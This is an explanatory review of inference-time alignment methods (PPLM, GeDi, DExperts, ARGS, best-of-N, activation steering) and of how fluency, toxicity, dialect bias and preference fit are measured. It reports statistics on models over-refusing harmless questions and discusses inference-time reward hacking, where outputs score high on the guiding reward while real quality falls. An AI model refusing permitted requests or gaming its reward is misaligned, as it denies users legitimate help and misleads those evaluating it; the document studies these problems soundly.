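# Quality loss and missed user preferences under inference-time alignment

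## How text is steered during generation, and how quality and fit are measured

Inference-time alignment methods steer a large language model's output during generation without changing its weights, the numbers set by training. They use a second model, a selection rule or a small addition to the model's internal computation to push the output toward a goal such as harmlessness, a cheerful tone or one reader's taste. This approach is also called test-time alignment or decoding-time alignment, and the model being steered is called the base model or the reference model.

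Researchers have reported two problems with inference-time alignment methods. The text can become less fluent, less relevant or less accurate, or it can read well but not suit the person who asked for it. Both problems are easier to understand if you know how models ordinarily generate text.

### Generation, and where steering enters it

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. A decoding rule then selects one token to add to the text, and the process repeats. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

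*From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) surveys the decoding rules in use. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Top-k sampling draws at random from the k most probable tokens. Temperature sampling first divides the logits by a constant, and a constant below one concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. Greedy decoding can get stuck in loops, and sampling from the full distribution occasionally draws a very unlikely token that makes the text incoherent. Because decoding alone can produce bad text, a fair test of steering compares steered and unsteered output under the same decoding rule.

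Steering enters this process at the token probabilities, at the choice among finished responses, or at the model's internal activations.

A program can steer token probabilities by changing the logits before the decoding rule chooses a token. The change often comes from a reward model, which is trained on human or AI comparisons to score responses. *ARGS* (2024) applies such a score at each decoding step. Reward-augmented decoding, as Welleck and colleagues describe it, scores only the k most probable candidates, multiplies each score by a weight and adds the result to the logit. Because partial responses are hard to score, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a separate "prefix scorer" to estimate the reward that the complete response would earn if the base model finished it without steering. In their example, the response begins "This paper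 will be". The base model rates "hated" as very likely and "liked" as only moderately likely, and a scorer for positive sentiment reverses the order. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) reports good results from steering only 20% to 80% of tokens, at points where the base model spreads its probability over many candidates.

Best-of-N samples N complete responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward score. It doesn't change how the model generates each token, which protects fluency to some degree, but it can only choose among the responses sampled.

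Activations are the lists of numbers that a model's layers pass to one another. Activation steering alters them during generation, often by adding a vector that strengthens or weakens some behaviour. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) groups the methods for finding such vectors into families. These include taking the difference between activations on contrasting inputs, reading directions off the model's representations, and finding vectors by optimisation. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) intervenes at the final hidden state, h, just before the model computes its logits. It adds a vector u to h, so the logits become W(h + u) + b instead of Wh + b.

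Which of these methods a person can use depends on their access to the model. Changing activations requires access to the model's internals. Changing token probabilities requires the logits, which Welleck and colleagues note that commercial interfaces increasingly withhold for practical and security reasons. Best-of-N requires only the ability to request several responses. In-context learning, which adapts a model by putting examples in its prompt, also works without access to internals or logits.

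### Reasons for leaving the weights alone

Retraining takes computing time and labelled data, and it requires access to the weights. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, add that fine-tuning can overwrite knowledge the model already had, and that steering lets users switch goals without retraining. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) also cites frozen or inaccessible weights as the reason for working at generation time. Entesari and colleagues point out that the right reward may differ from user to user, change over time, or come from an outside evaluator that returns only a score. A company that serves one model to millions of people can hardly keep a retrained copy for each.

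The claim that steering spares the model's other abilities deserves more caution. In a small comparison by Pan and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-chat refused 5% of harmless questions without any intervention. SafeDecoding, a fine-tuning method, raised that to 54%, whereas SCANS, which steers activations, lowered it to below 1% and still defended against nearly 98% of adversarial attacks. But RA-LLM, which also needs no training, raised refusals to 36%. This evidence is limited because it covers only one model and one kind of goal, and Pan and colleagues warn in the same survey that methods that alter hidden states may hurt performance on tasks they don't target. These methods also tend to slow generation.

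### The target distribution

Many of these methods aim, exactly or roughly, at the same distribution over responses:

q(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt and y is a complete response. The base model's probability for that response is p(y | x), and the response's reward is r(x, y). The positive number β sets how much the reward counts, and exp means e raised to the power in the brackets. Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Welleck and colleagues explain that a very large β returns the base model, while a β close to zero leaves only the responses with the highest reward.

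The steered distribution given by the formula maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. KL divergence measures how far the steered distribution has moved from the base distribution. It is the average, over responses drawn from the steered distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's steered and base probabilities. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as steering puts more weight on responses that the base model rarely produces. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) describes the penalty as a way of trading reward against fidelity to the original model.

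Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The base model gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. At β = 1, the first keeps a weight of 0.9, and the second gets 0.1 × e, or about 0.272. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives the second response a probability of about 23%. At β = 0.2, the exponent becomes 5, so the second response's weight rises to about 14.8 and its probability to about 94%. The two responses are equally likely near β = 0.46. Above that value, the second response remains less likely despite its higher score, because the base model favors the first so strongly. The KL divergence from the base model rises from about 0.07 at β = 1 to 1.96 at β = 0.2, and would be 2.30 if the second response were always returned.

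Guidance strength is the weight given to the steering signal relative to the base model's own probabilities. In the formula above it is 1/β, but notation varies between papers. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) multiplies the reward by β, so a larger β means stronger steering. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the reward by λ, while Entesari and colleagues divide it by λ. In best-of-N, the number of samples controls the strength. In activation steering, the length of the added vector does so only loosely, since Entesari and colleagues point out that two vectors of equal length can change token probabilities by very different amounts. A vector that raises every logit equally doesn't change the probabilities, because softmax cancels it. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the usual practice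 as ad hoc tuning, where too little strength leaves behaviour unchanged and too much degrades performance.

Sampling exactly from the target is infeasible for real responses. Khalaf and colleagues explain that the probability of even one next token depends on a sum over every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. Practical methods therefore approximate the target, and an approximation can produce bad text that the target itself makes very unlikely.

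KL divergence can also serve as a proxy for deterioration. Mudgal and colleagues use it this way and concentrate on values below 10, because they expect clear signs of overfitting to the reward beyond that point. For best-of-N, they use an upper bound on the divergence, log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 3.2 for 64 samples. However, KL divergence doesn't show whether a change improves the text, since correcting an error and garbling a sentence can move the distribution equally far.

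### Quality loss and preference mismatch

Quality loss means that the text gets worse by standards most readers share, such as grammar, coherence, relevance and accuracy. Preference mismatch means that the text, even if well written, does not match what the user said or showed they wanted.

Suppose a user writes, "Why does bread rise? Two sentences, no technical words." One steered model replies, "Yeast eats the sugar sugar and air air the dough. Up goes bread bread the up." This reply has the right length and uses plain words, but it is terribly written. Another model returns four polished, correct paragraphs on fermentation and gluten networks, but the user wanted a short answer without technical words.

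The two failures need different fixes. Lowering the guidance strength might fix the first reply, but it would do little for the second if the reward model has learned that people like long answers.

Over-steering means pushing so far from the base model that the output degenerates and even the reward falls. *PIVOT* (2026) found this pattern, with relevance and fluency dropping sharply at high steering strengths. In reward hacking, the reward model's score rises while an independent measure of quality falls. Some damage fits neither description. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book about the training-time counterpart of these methods, notes that too much optimisation can leave a model verbose, sycophantic or rigid without any measurable hacking.

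### What the measures catch and miss

Perplexity is the usual quick measure of fluency. A scoring model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and perplexity is e raised to the average negative natural logarithm of those probabilities. Lower values mean more predictable text. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10.

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, which is an unreliable guide to quality. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, found that short texts tend to score worse than long ones, that punctuation can sway the result, and that repeated passages improve it. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) reports the same problem with repetition when altering activations. After 20 copies of one token, a scoring model assigns high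 probability to another copy, so a broken response can get a very low perplexity. The choice of scoring model matters too. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) had the generating model score its own text and found that human writing generally had higher perplexity than machine writing. Treating low perplexity as a sign of quality would therefore rank the model's writing above people's, which is a reason to distrust the measure.

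Repetition counts catch some of the damage that perplexity misses. The count is typically the share of three-token or four-token sequences that occur more than once. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), repetition and perplexity rose together as the method steered more positions, so perplexity can sometimes detect the damage too. A repetition count can also miss damage, since word salad without a repeated phrase scores perfectly, and it penalizes intentional repetition such as a song's refrain.

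Ratings from a capable language model, used as a judge, come closer to a reader's opinion. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o to rate writing quality from 1 to 5, with instructions to disregard content. Unsteered responses averaged 4.16 and ordinary steered ones 3.98. This is a small loss in writing quality, but because the judge disregards content, the rating cannot detect a fluent answer to the wrong question. Ratings given under broader instructions reflect more aspects of the response, but also the judge's own tastes.

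Task accuracy can be checked against known right answers. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) measured it on commonsense questions and grade-school mathematics, and found that it rose with steering strength until the strongest setting, where it began to fall. A correct answer can still be rude, rambling or in the wrong style, and accuracy covers only the tasks tested.

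Reward scores are convenient because the reward model is already available, but they are only as good as that model. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) compared the scores of a reward model built on GPT-J with human ratings, found poor agreement, and advised against using such models as evaluators. A high score on a reward model benchmark does not show that a reward model is reliable either, since existing models scored about 20 points lower on average on *RewardBench 2* (2025) than on its predecessor. Scores on the newer benchmark correlate with how well a reward model works in best-of-N, which makes them a better guide to that use.

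A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one system's response to another's. It depends on the opponent, the prompts and the judge, and often on response length. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) lists an old version of GPT-4 with a win rate of 22.1% on the AlpacaEval benchmark, or 35.3% after a correction for length. The same model has a win rate of 50% on Arena-Hard because that benchmark uses it as the opponent. A steering method that makes answers longer can raise its uncorrected win rate without improving the answers.

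For personal preferences, researchers can also compare the output with text the user wrote, by counting shared words and phrases or by measuring how close the two texts are in a model's representation space. Unlike a general fluency score, this comparison uses evidence about the specific user. But two good answers may share few words, and similarity in topic can be mistaken for similarity in style. People also do not always want to read what they would have written.

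### Why the guiding reward model makes a bad examiner

Suppose sixteen responses are equally good, and the reward model's score for each equals its true quality plus a random error. Best-of-16 returns the response with the largest error in its favour. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the winning score exceeds the true quality by about 1.8 standard deviations on average. The method therefore appears to have improved the text when the same reward model is used to evaluate it, but an independent judge would find no improvement. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to be the one who most overestimated the item. Token-level steering can lead to the same error because it uses the score to build the response.

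*Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), an otherwise careful paper, follows the common practice of reporting the average reward from the same reward model that guided generation. It also reports how often responses to 520 harmful requests were harmful. Going from best-of-32 to best-of-64 raised the average reward for all four models in the main comparison, but the harmful rate hardly changed. It stayed at 28.27% for the three-billion-parameter base model, rose for two of the others and fell for the third, each time by about one request in the 520. Those changes are too small to be evidence of reward hacking, but a reader who saw only the average rewards would have concluded that the extra samples improved safety, which the harmful rates don't show.

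Scoring responses with the same reward that guided their generation does no harm when that reward is itself the goal. Mudgal and colleagues use response length as the reward in one experiment because a token count can't be exploited. They generally define win rate by comparing two responses on the guiding reward, but for helpfulness and summarisation they use a larger language model as the judge.

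The standard way to avoid scoring a method with the reward it was optimized for is to use held-out evaluators. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), a work on image generation, keeps its training reward separate from its test evaluators. *ArGen* (2025) reports an improvement under both its original judge and a judge from a different model family. This agreement is limited evidence, because two models may have learned the same bias from similar data. Human raters would help, but they are expensive. The human evaluation in *Manifold Drift* covers 30 prompts and uses one annotator, who was also an author.

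An independent judge is hardest to find for personal preferences, because the individual user is the final authority on them. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that reward models fitted to one person's limited feedback are especially prone to shortcuts that score well but miss what the user wants. General-purpose models are not yet dependable judges of these preferences either. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models recognise individual preferences, the best frontier model tested scored below 76% accuracy in every domain.

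## Early decoders built to reduce toxic text

Much of the early work on steering during generation tried to stop language models from producing insults. GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on web pages and released in 2019, could continue a harmless sentence with a slur. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured how often this happens by cutting 100,000 sentences from web text in half and having models continue the first half. Perspective API, a commercial classifier, then scored each continuation for toxicity, which it defines as rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion. The score estimates the probability that a text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. When GPT-2 continued each non-toxic prompt 25 times, 48% of those prompts led to at least one continuation that scored 0.5 or more.

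PPLM, GeDi and DExperts steer GPT-2 away from toxic text without changing its weights. Tests of these methods gave early evidence that steering can make text less fluent, and that the damage can be worse for some groups of people than for others.

### How PPLM, GeDi and DExperts work

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, which steers a language model with a small classifier trained on the model's own hidden representations. As GPT-2 generates text, each layer stores numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token, and the model uses them to predict the next one. PPLM computes the gradient of the classifier's log-probability for the desired attribute, which is the change to the stored numbers that raises that log-probability fastest. It moves the numbers slightly in that direction, usually 3 to 10 times per token, and GPT-2 then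 predicts the next token from the altered numbers.

Unrestrained, this procedure soon produces text that scores well on the classifier but is unrealistic. Dathathri and colleagues therefore added a KL divergence penalty to each update. They also sampled from a weighted geometric mean of the altered and original distributions, which keeps the output closer to that of ordinary GPT-2.

The restraints only partly preserved fluency. When PPLM steered sentiment, human raters gave its text an average fluency of 2.79 out of 5, compared with 3.54 for unsteered GPT-2. Perplexity was almost the same (41.8 with steering and 42.1 without), so it did not reflect the drop that raters noticed. Generating several passages, discarding repetitive ones and keeping the one the classifier scored highest raised fluency to 3.29.

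PPLM is also slow, because it needs several passes through the model for every token. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, replaced the gradients with a smaller language model that can write in either of two labelled classes, such as toxic and non-toxic. For each candidate token, the small model computes how probable the text would be under each label. If the two classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the text belongs to the desired class:

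P(desired | text) = P(text | desired) / [ P(text | desired) + P(text | undesired) ]

GeDi applies a length correction to these probabilities, multiplies the base model's probability for each token by the class probability raised to a power, ω, and rescales the results to add up to one. Comparing two classes helps because it cancels what they share. For example, a small model trained on film reviews favours words like "cinematic" under both labels, so the comparison removes most of that preference and leaves the difference in sentiment.

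The exponent ω is GeDi's guidance strength, and its recommended value is 30. At that setting, a token with a class probability of 0.9 gets a multiplier about 34 times as large as one with 0.8, so a small error in the class probabilities can outweigh the base model's probabilities. Krause and colleagues nonetheless reported that GeDi made GPT-2 much less toxic without reducing linguistic quality, and that it ran more than 30 times faster than PPLM.

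Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two additional language models. They trained an "expert" on non-toxic online comments and an "anti-expert" on toxic ones, then combined their logits with those of the base model:

P(next token) = softmax( z + α (z⁺ − z⁻) )

Here z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, and α sets the guidance strength. The formula is equivalent to multiplying each token's base probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α and rescaling. At α = 2, the value used in the toxicity experiments, a token half as likely under the expert as under the anti-expert keeps a quarter of its weight before rescaling.

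DExperts also limits the candidates to the base model's most probable tokens, which together hold 90% of its probability. The expert can reorder these tokens but can't bring back a very unlikely word that would make the sentence incoherent.

### Lower toxicity at higher perplexity

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They used GPT-2 Large as the base model and generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens per prompt. PPLM took about 25 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.09 seconds for GPT-2 alone, so they tested it on only 1,000 prompts. They measured toxicity with Perspective API and perplexity with the larger GPT-2 XL. They also tested DAPT, which changes the base model's weights by training it further on non-toxic text.

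| Method | Average highest toxicity score in 25 continuations | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.45 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 51.8% | 32.58 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.485 | 46.4% | 40.61 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.21 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.03 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 19.1% | 52.02 |
| DExperts, small experts | 0.302 | 11.8% | 38.20 |
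| DExperts, medium experts | 0.307 | 12.5% | 32.51 |
| DExperts, large experts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.41 |

Every method raised perplexity, but some reduced toxicity much more than others. GeDi cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation by more than half, but more than doubled perplexity. DExperts with large experts cut that share by three quarters and raised perplexity by 27%. PPLM raised perplexity about as much as DExperts did but hardly reduced toxicity.

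The version of DExperts without an expert shows why the expert matters. Compared with GPT-2, an anti-expert trained on toxic comments learns both toxicity and the general style of online comments, so subtracting its logits pushes the text away from both. An expert trained on non-toxic comments learns the same style, so subtracting the anti-expert's logits from the expert's mostly leaves the difference in toxicity.

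PPLM's poor result may not be typical. Liu and colleagues chose its settings from a search on only twenty prompts. Gehman and colleagues had found that PPLM lowered the share of non-toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 48% to 17%. However, they generated only 10 continuations per prompt with PPLM, which left fewer chances for a toxic one to appear, and they used a smaller GPT-2 model and a different classifier.

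In a human evaluation on 120 prompts, raters judged DExperts as fluent as unsteered GPT-2, despite its 27% higher perplexity. GeDi's perplexity is hard to interpret because its recommended settings penalise repetition, and repetition lowers perplexity. But human raters in a separate study, discussed below, found that GeDi strayed from the topic.

An average can also hide whether quality drops evenly or only in a few passages. When Liu and colleagues used PPLM to make text more positive, the output's average perplexity was 142, compared with 29 for GPT-2. They traced the high average to occasional passages with extremely high perplexity, which suggests that PPLM sometimes broke down completely.

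### Unequal damage across dialects and groups

These averages also don't show whose language suffers. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-2 Medium with PPLM, GeDi, DAPT and filtering, which meant generating ten responses and keeping the least toxic. They used non-toxic tweets in African American English and equivalent tweets in what they call White-Aligned English. They also collected 1,000 non-toxic tweets that mention minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

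Their first test measured the steered model's perplexity on these tweets, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the words people actually wrote. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-Aligned English tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mention minority identities. With GeDi, the gap between dialects grew with guidance strength. Perplexity on African American English was about three times that on White-Aligned English for unsteered GPT-2, and almost 400 times at the strongest GeDi setting tested.

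That last figure comes from an extreme setting, and it doesn't mean quality fell 400-fold, because a steered model can give a particular tweet a tiny probability and still write a decent one of its own. So Xu and colleagues also gave the models the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and asked crowdworkers to compare the continuations with those from unsteered GPT-2.

All four methods reduced toxicity. More than 80% of annotators found GeDi less on-topic than GPT-2, and annotators rated every method except DAPT less fluent than GPT-2. Results were worse for African American English prompts in topic, fluency and style. Annotators preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic only half as often when prompts were in African American English as when they were in White-Aligned English.

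Xu and colleagues attribute this to the labelled comments that all four methods rely on. Crowdworkers who don't know African American English often mistakenly label it toxic. Many genuinely toxic comments attack minority groups, so words for those groups appear often in toxic examples. A classifier trained on such data can learn that the dialect or the word "gay" is a sign of toxicity.

The decoder then acts on the classifier's error at every token. Suppose a user begins, "My brother is gay and his husband". A biased classifier may score continuations about the couple lower than ones that change the subject. The decoder would then steer the text off-topic, although nothing in the user's sentence was toxic. Stronger guidance amplifies the classifier's mistakes along with its correct judgements.

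This test didn't include DExperts, but Liu and colleagues trained its expert and anti-expert on the same collection of comments, so it could have the same problem. The human ratings may also be unreliable, since if crowdworkers often misjudge African American English when they label toxicity, they may misjudge its fluency and style too. However, the perplexity results don't depend on those raters, and they show the same trend.

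### Disagreement between toxicity scores and human raters

A biased classifier can also make evaluations unreliable. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) compared Perspective API with human raters, using a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They tested a training-data filter, PPLM, and an output filter that generated up to four continuations and stopped when one passed a separate classifier. The share of non-toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 44% to 25% with PPLM, 5% with the output filter, and 1% with all three methods combined.

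Human raters confirmed that the methods reduced toxicity overall. But after strong detoxification, they judged most of the passages with very high Perspective API toxicity scores to be harmless. One such passage, an advertisement for double bass lessons, scored 0.95. The correlation between human ratings and the API's scores fell from 0.49 for the unsteered model to 0.35 with the output filter, but rose to 0.59 with PPLM.

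The scores also exaggerated differences between dialects. Perspective API scored 27.9% of tweets in African American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of those in White-Aligned English. Welbl and colleagues used tweets from both groups as prompts for the model trained on the most heavily filtered data. By the automatic measure, 22% of the African American English prompts and 14% of the others led to a toxic continuation. Human raters gave the continuations average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, respectively, a difference well within the margin of error for samples of 100.

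Filtering the training data reduced the model's ability to predict African American English more than White-Aligned English. This supports Xu and colleagues' finding about biased labels, although it concerns training rather than steering. For output filters, Welbl and colleagues showed that the usual measure can miss such harm. They found that loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity, rose by small, similar amounts (0.09 to 0.13) on text about different groups.

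Loss can rise only slightly even when a filter removes almost all text on a subject. Suppose a filter accepts a text about women only once in 100 million attempts. The filter acts once per document, so the penalty is spread over all the document's tokens. For a document of 100 tokens, the loss can rise by at most 0.18 per token.

Welbl and colleagues found almost no difference in grammar, comprehensibility or consistency between steered and unsteered text. This appears to conflict with the ratings that Xu and colleagues collected, but the studies used different prompts, and Welbl and colleagues removed degenerate PPLM passages before the human evaluation. Their ratings therefore cover only the remaining text and don't measure how often PPLM produced degenerate text.

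### Evidence from newer models

Later researchers have combined other pairs of models and replaced PPLM's repeated gradient updates with vectors added to activations. These changes make steering faster but don't remove bias from the labels. Many newer decoders use reward models, and *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports that reward models are biased against African American Language, another name for the dialect. Some of the paper's converted text looks misspelled, though, which could partly explain a low score. One example turns "date of birth" into "date of buth" and "lines of credit" into "lans of credit".

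Safety measures don't necessarily widen differences between dialects. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared the standard version of Llama 3.1 8B with an uncensored one on prompts in African American English. The uncensored model's answers scored 11% higher on a measure of reading ease, while accuracy fell by only 1%. The paper interprets this as a sign that the safeguards had moderated the model's tendency to simplify answers for speakers of the dialect. The experiment did not test steering during generation.

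No one appears to have published a repeat of the dialect tests by Xu and colleagues on a model from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether PPLM, GeDi or DExperts would still do more damage to African American English, or how large the gap would be.

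## Choosing each token with a reward model

PPLM, GeDi and DExperts each needed a classifier or a set of small language models trained for one attribute, such as toxicity. Reward models allow broader goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Developers who train chatbots on human feedback often already have a model that scores responses for these qualities, and a decoder can use it to choose each token. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li did this in *ARGS* (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search). Researchers still use ARGS as a baseline, for example in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026).

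The main difficulty is that reward models usually learn from complete responses, while a decoder needs scores for unfinished ones.

### How ARGS selects a token

At each step, ARGS takes the k tokens that the base model considers most probable. It appends each one to the text so far, has the reward model score the result, and computes:

score(v) = log p(v | text so far) + w · r(text so far + v)

Here v is a candidate token, r is the reward and w is the guidance strength. The greedy version adds the token with the highest score, and the stochastic version samples among the candidates, favouring higher scores. Neither version can choose a token outside the top k, however high its reward.

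Suppose token A has a probability of 0.6 and a reward of 0.2, while token B has a probability of 0.05 and a reward of 1.0. The natural logarithms of the probabilities are about −0.51 and −3.00, so B's score is 2.48 lower than A's when the reward weight w is 0. Each unit of w narrows the gap by 0.8, the difference between the rewards, so B scores higher once w exceeds 2.48 / 0.8, or about 3.1. Greedy selection switches abruptly, always picking A at w = 3.0 and always picking B at w = 3.2, although B is twelve times less likely than A under the base model.

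An illustration in *ARGS* starts with the words "Hacking a bank account". The base model scores "requires" slightly higher than "is" (0.75 to 0.63), but the reward model scores them 0.32 and 0.78. With a weight of 2 on the reward, the totals are 1.39 and 2.19, so the decoder picks "is" and then generates text describing hacking as illegal and unethical. The choice led to a good continuation here, but "is" could also have been followed by "easy if you know the password".

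Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling the weight w, so published weights are hard to compare without knowing the scale of the rewards. Khanov and colleagues used 1.5 with one family of models and 2 with another, while *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* used 1.0 for dialogue and 0.5 for its other benchmarks.

### Results as the weight grew

Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS mainly on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers marked the more helpful and harmless of two responses. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the preferred responses to make the base model, then trained a reward model that picked the preferred response in 74.58% of validation pairs. They chose w = 1.5 and k = 10 because those values gave the highest average reward on validation prompts.

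With these settings, the average reward rose from 5.73 for ordinary greedy decoding to 6.87. A diversity score based on repeated word sequences improved from 0.619 to 0.670. Coherence, measured as the similarity between vector representations of the prompt and the response, fell from 0.544 to 0.526.

As the weight increased, the average reward rose to a peak and then fell. Responses stayed coherent at weights of 0.5 and 1 but became less coherent when the weight was too large. The fall in reward is over-steering, since the reward model that guided every token gave the finished responses lower scores. Khanov and colleagues suspected that a high weight favours short-term reward at the expense of the whole response.

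GPT-4 also compared responses to 300 prompts. It rated ARGS at least as good as greedy decoding in 64.33% of cases and at least as good as top-k sampling in 54.33%. Ties count in favour of ARGS, so a method no better than its rival would also score above 50%. The 54.33% result is therefore weak evidence that ARGS improves on top-k sampling.

Some ARGS responses were repetitive even at the recommended weight. When a user asked about materials for winter gloves, the unsteered model replied that it didn't understand the question. ARGS suggested leather, which was more useful, but began seven sentences with "They are also". Its advice on teaching a child addition had five consecutive sentences starting "I think the best way to". The reward model may not be the cause, because greedy decoding is prone to loops anyway. The unsteered model also repeated itself in another example, asking a user three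 times how many strings of lights they wanted to connect.

### Why scores for unfinished text are unreliable

A reward model typically learns from pairs of complete responses to the same prompt. Training minimises the following loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred response) − r(x, rejected response) )

The function σ converts the difference between the scores into a probability that people would prefer the first response. This is the Bradley-Terry model. The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's, but it does not directly constrain the scores of the responses' openings.

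Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, proved that a reward model trained this way may give unfinished text any score. They treat a response's score as a running total of rewards for its tokens. Training constrains the final total but not the individual rewards. For example, a four-token response with a total of 3 could have token rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 3, or of 5, −4, 1 and 1. Both patterns fit the training data equally well, but the first gives the decoder no guidance until the last token, while the second strongly favors the first token and then penalizes the second.

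The proof shows that training doesn't guarantee sensible scores for fragments, but a neural network may still apply some of what it learned from complete responses to incomplete ones. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Outcomes to Processes*. They cut both responses in pairs from HH-RLHF to the same length and checked whether the reward model gave the higher score to the opening of the preferred response. It did so for 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens, where guessing would give 50%.

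No scorer could reach 100% on this test, because a response can start well and end badly. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 to judge the fragments in place of humans. Their choices matched the final ranking for fewer than 45% of pairs at 5 tokens and fewer than 65% at 50. The reward models agreed with these judges more than 65% of the time at every length. The reward models could therefore recognise an opening that looked good, but such an opening did not reliably predict the better response.

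This matters most in tasks where an early mistake ruins the answer. Xie and colleagues tested several decoders on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with two small Llama 3.2 models. They ran the decoders with an existing reward model and then with a version they had retrained on partial solutions. Beam search, an alternative to ARGS, keeps several partial texts and extends the most promising ones by a token or a longer chunk at a time.

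| Method | 1B model, original reward | 1B model, retrained reward | 3B model, original reward | 3B model, retrained reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 54.0% | – | 61.5% | – |
| ARGS | 45.5% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 61.0% |
| Token-level beam search | 54.5% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 66.0% |
| Chunk-level beam search | 57.5% | 61.0% | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Best-of-16 | 63.5% | 65.5% | 70.5% | 72.5% |

With the original reward model, ARGS solved fewer problems than the unsteered models. Choosing each token for reward also lowered the average reward of the solutions, from −2.45 to −3.82 for the smaller model. The same reward model worked much better in best-of-16, where it scored only complete solutions. This fits the diagnosis, although best-of-16 and beam search also had the advantage of considering several solutions.

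### Training the reward model on openings

One fix is to train the reward model on unfinished text too. Rashid and colleagues cut each pair of responses at every length and trained the reward model to score the preferred response's opening above the other response's opening. Their decoder, PARGS, otherwise works like ARGS but normally samples tokens instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

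They evaluated PARGS on 100 examples from each of two tasks and scored the results with a reward model for complete responses. The first task was summarising Reddit posts with GPT-2 Large. The average reward was 1.57 for ARGS, 2.06 for a greedy version of PARGS and 2.36 for PARGS with sampling, which is close to the 2.41 for a model they had retrained by reinforcement learning. GPT-4 chose the PARGS summary over the ARGS one in 73% of comparisons.

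In dialogue with Llama-2-7B, PARGS improved little on ARGS. ARGS and greedy PARGS both had an average reward of −0.97, and sampling raised PARGS only to −0.88, a gain smaller than the standard error of either score. GPT-4 preferred PARGS in 49% of comparisons with ARGS and ARGS in 40%. Best-of-N did much better, with an average reward of 0.17, and GPT-4 preferred it to PARGS by 53% to 36%.

The training labels may be part of the reason. This method labels an opening as better whenever its full response was better, but the judges used by Xie and colleagues often disagreed with such labels, especially for short fragments. Training on these labels can therefore teach the reward model to prefer text that reads badly.

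Xie and colleagues addressed this with a second reward model that compares the two openings in each pair. They discarded pairs where the model's ranking differed from the label, and gave more weight in training to the remaining pairs on which the model was more confident.

They also tested their method without this check. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on HH-RLHF, the average reward under ARGS was then 2.37, down from 2.51 with the original reward model. GPT-4 rated 46% of the responses at least as good as unsteered ones, down from 56.33%. One answer about scrambled eggs with tomatoes ended "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve." With the check, the average reward rose to 2.60, and GPT-4 rated 57% of responses at least as good as unsteered ones.

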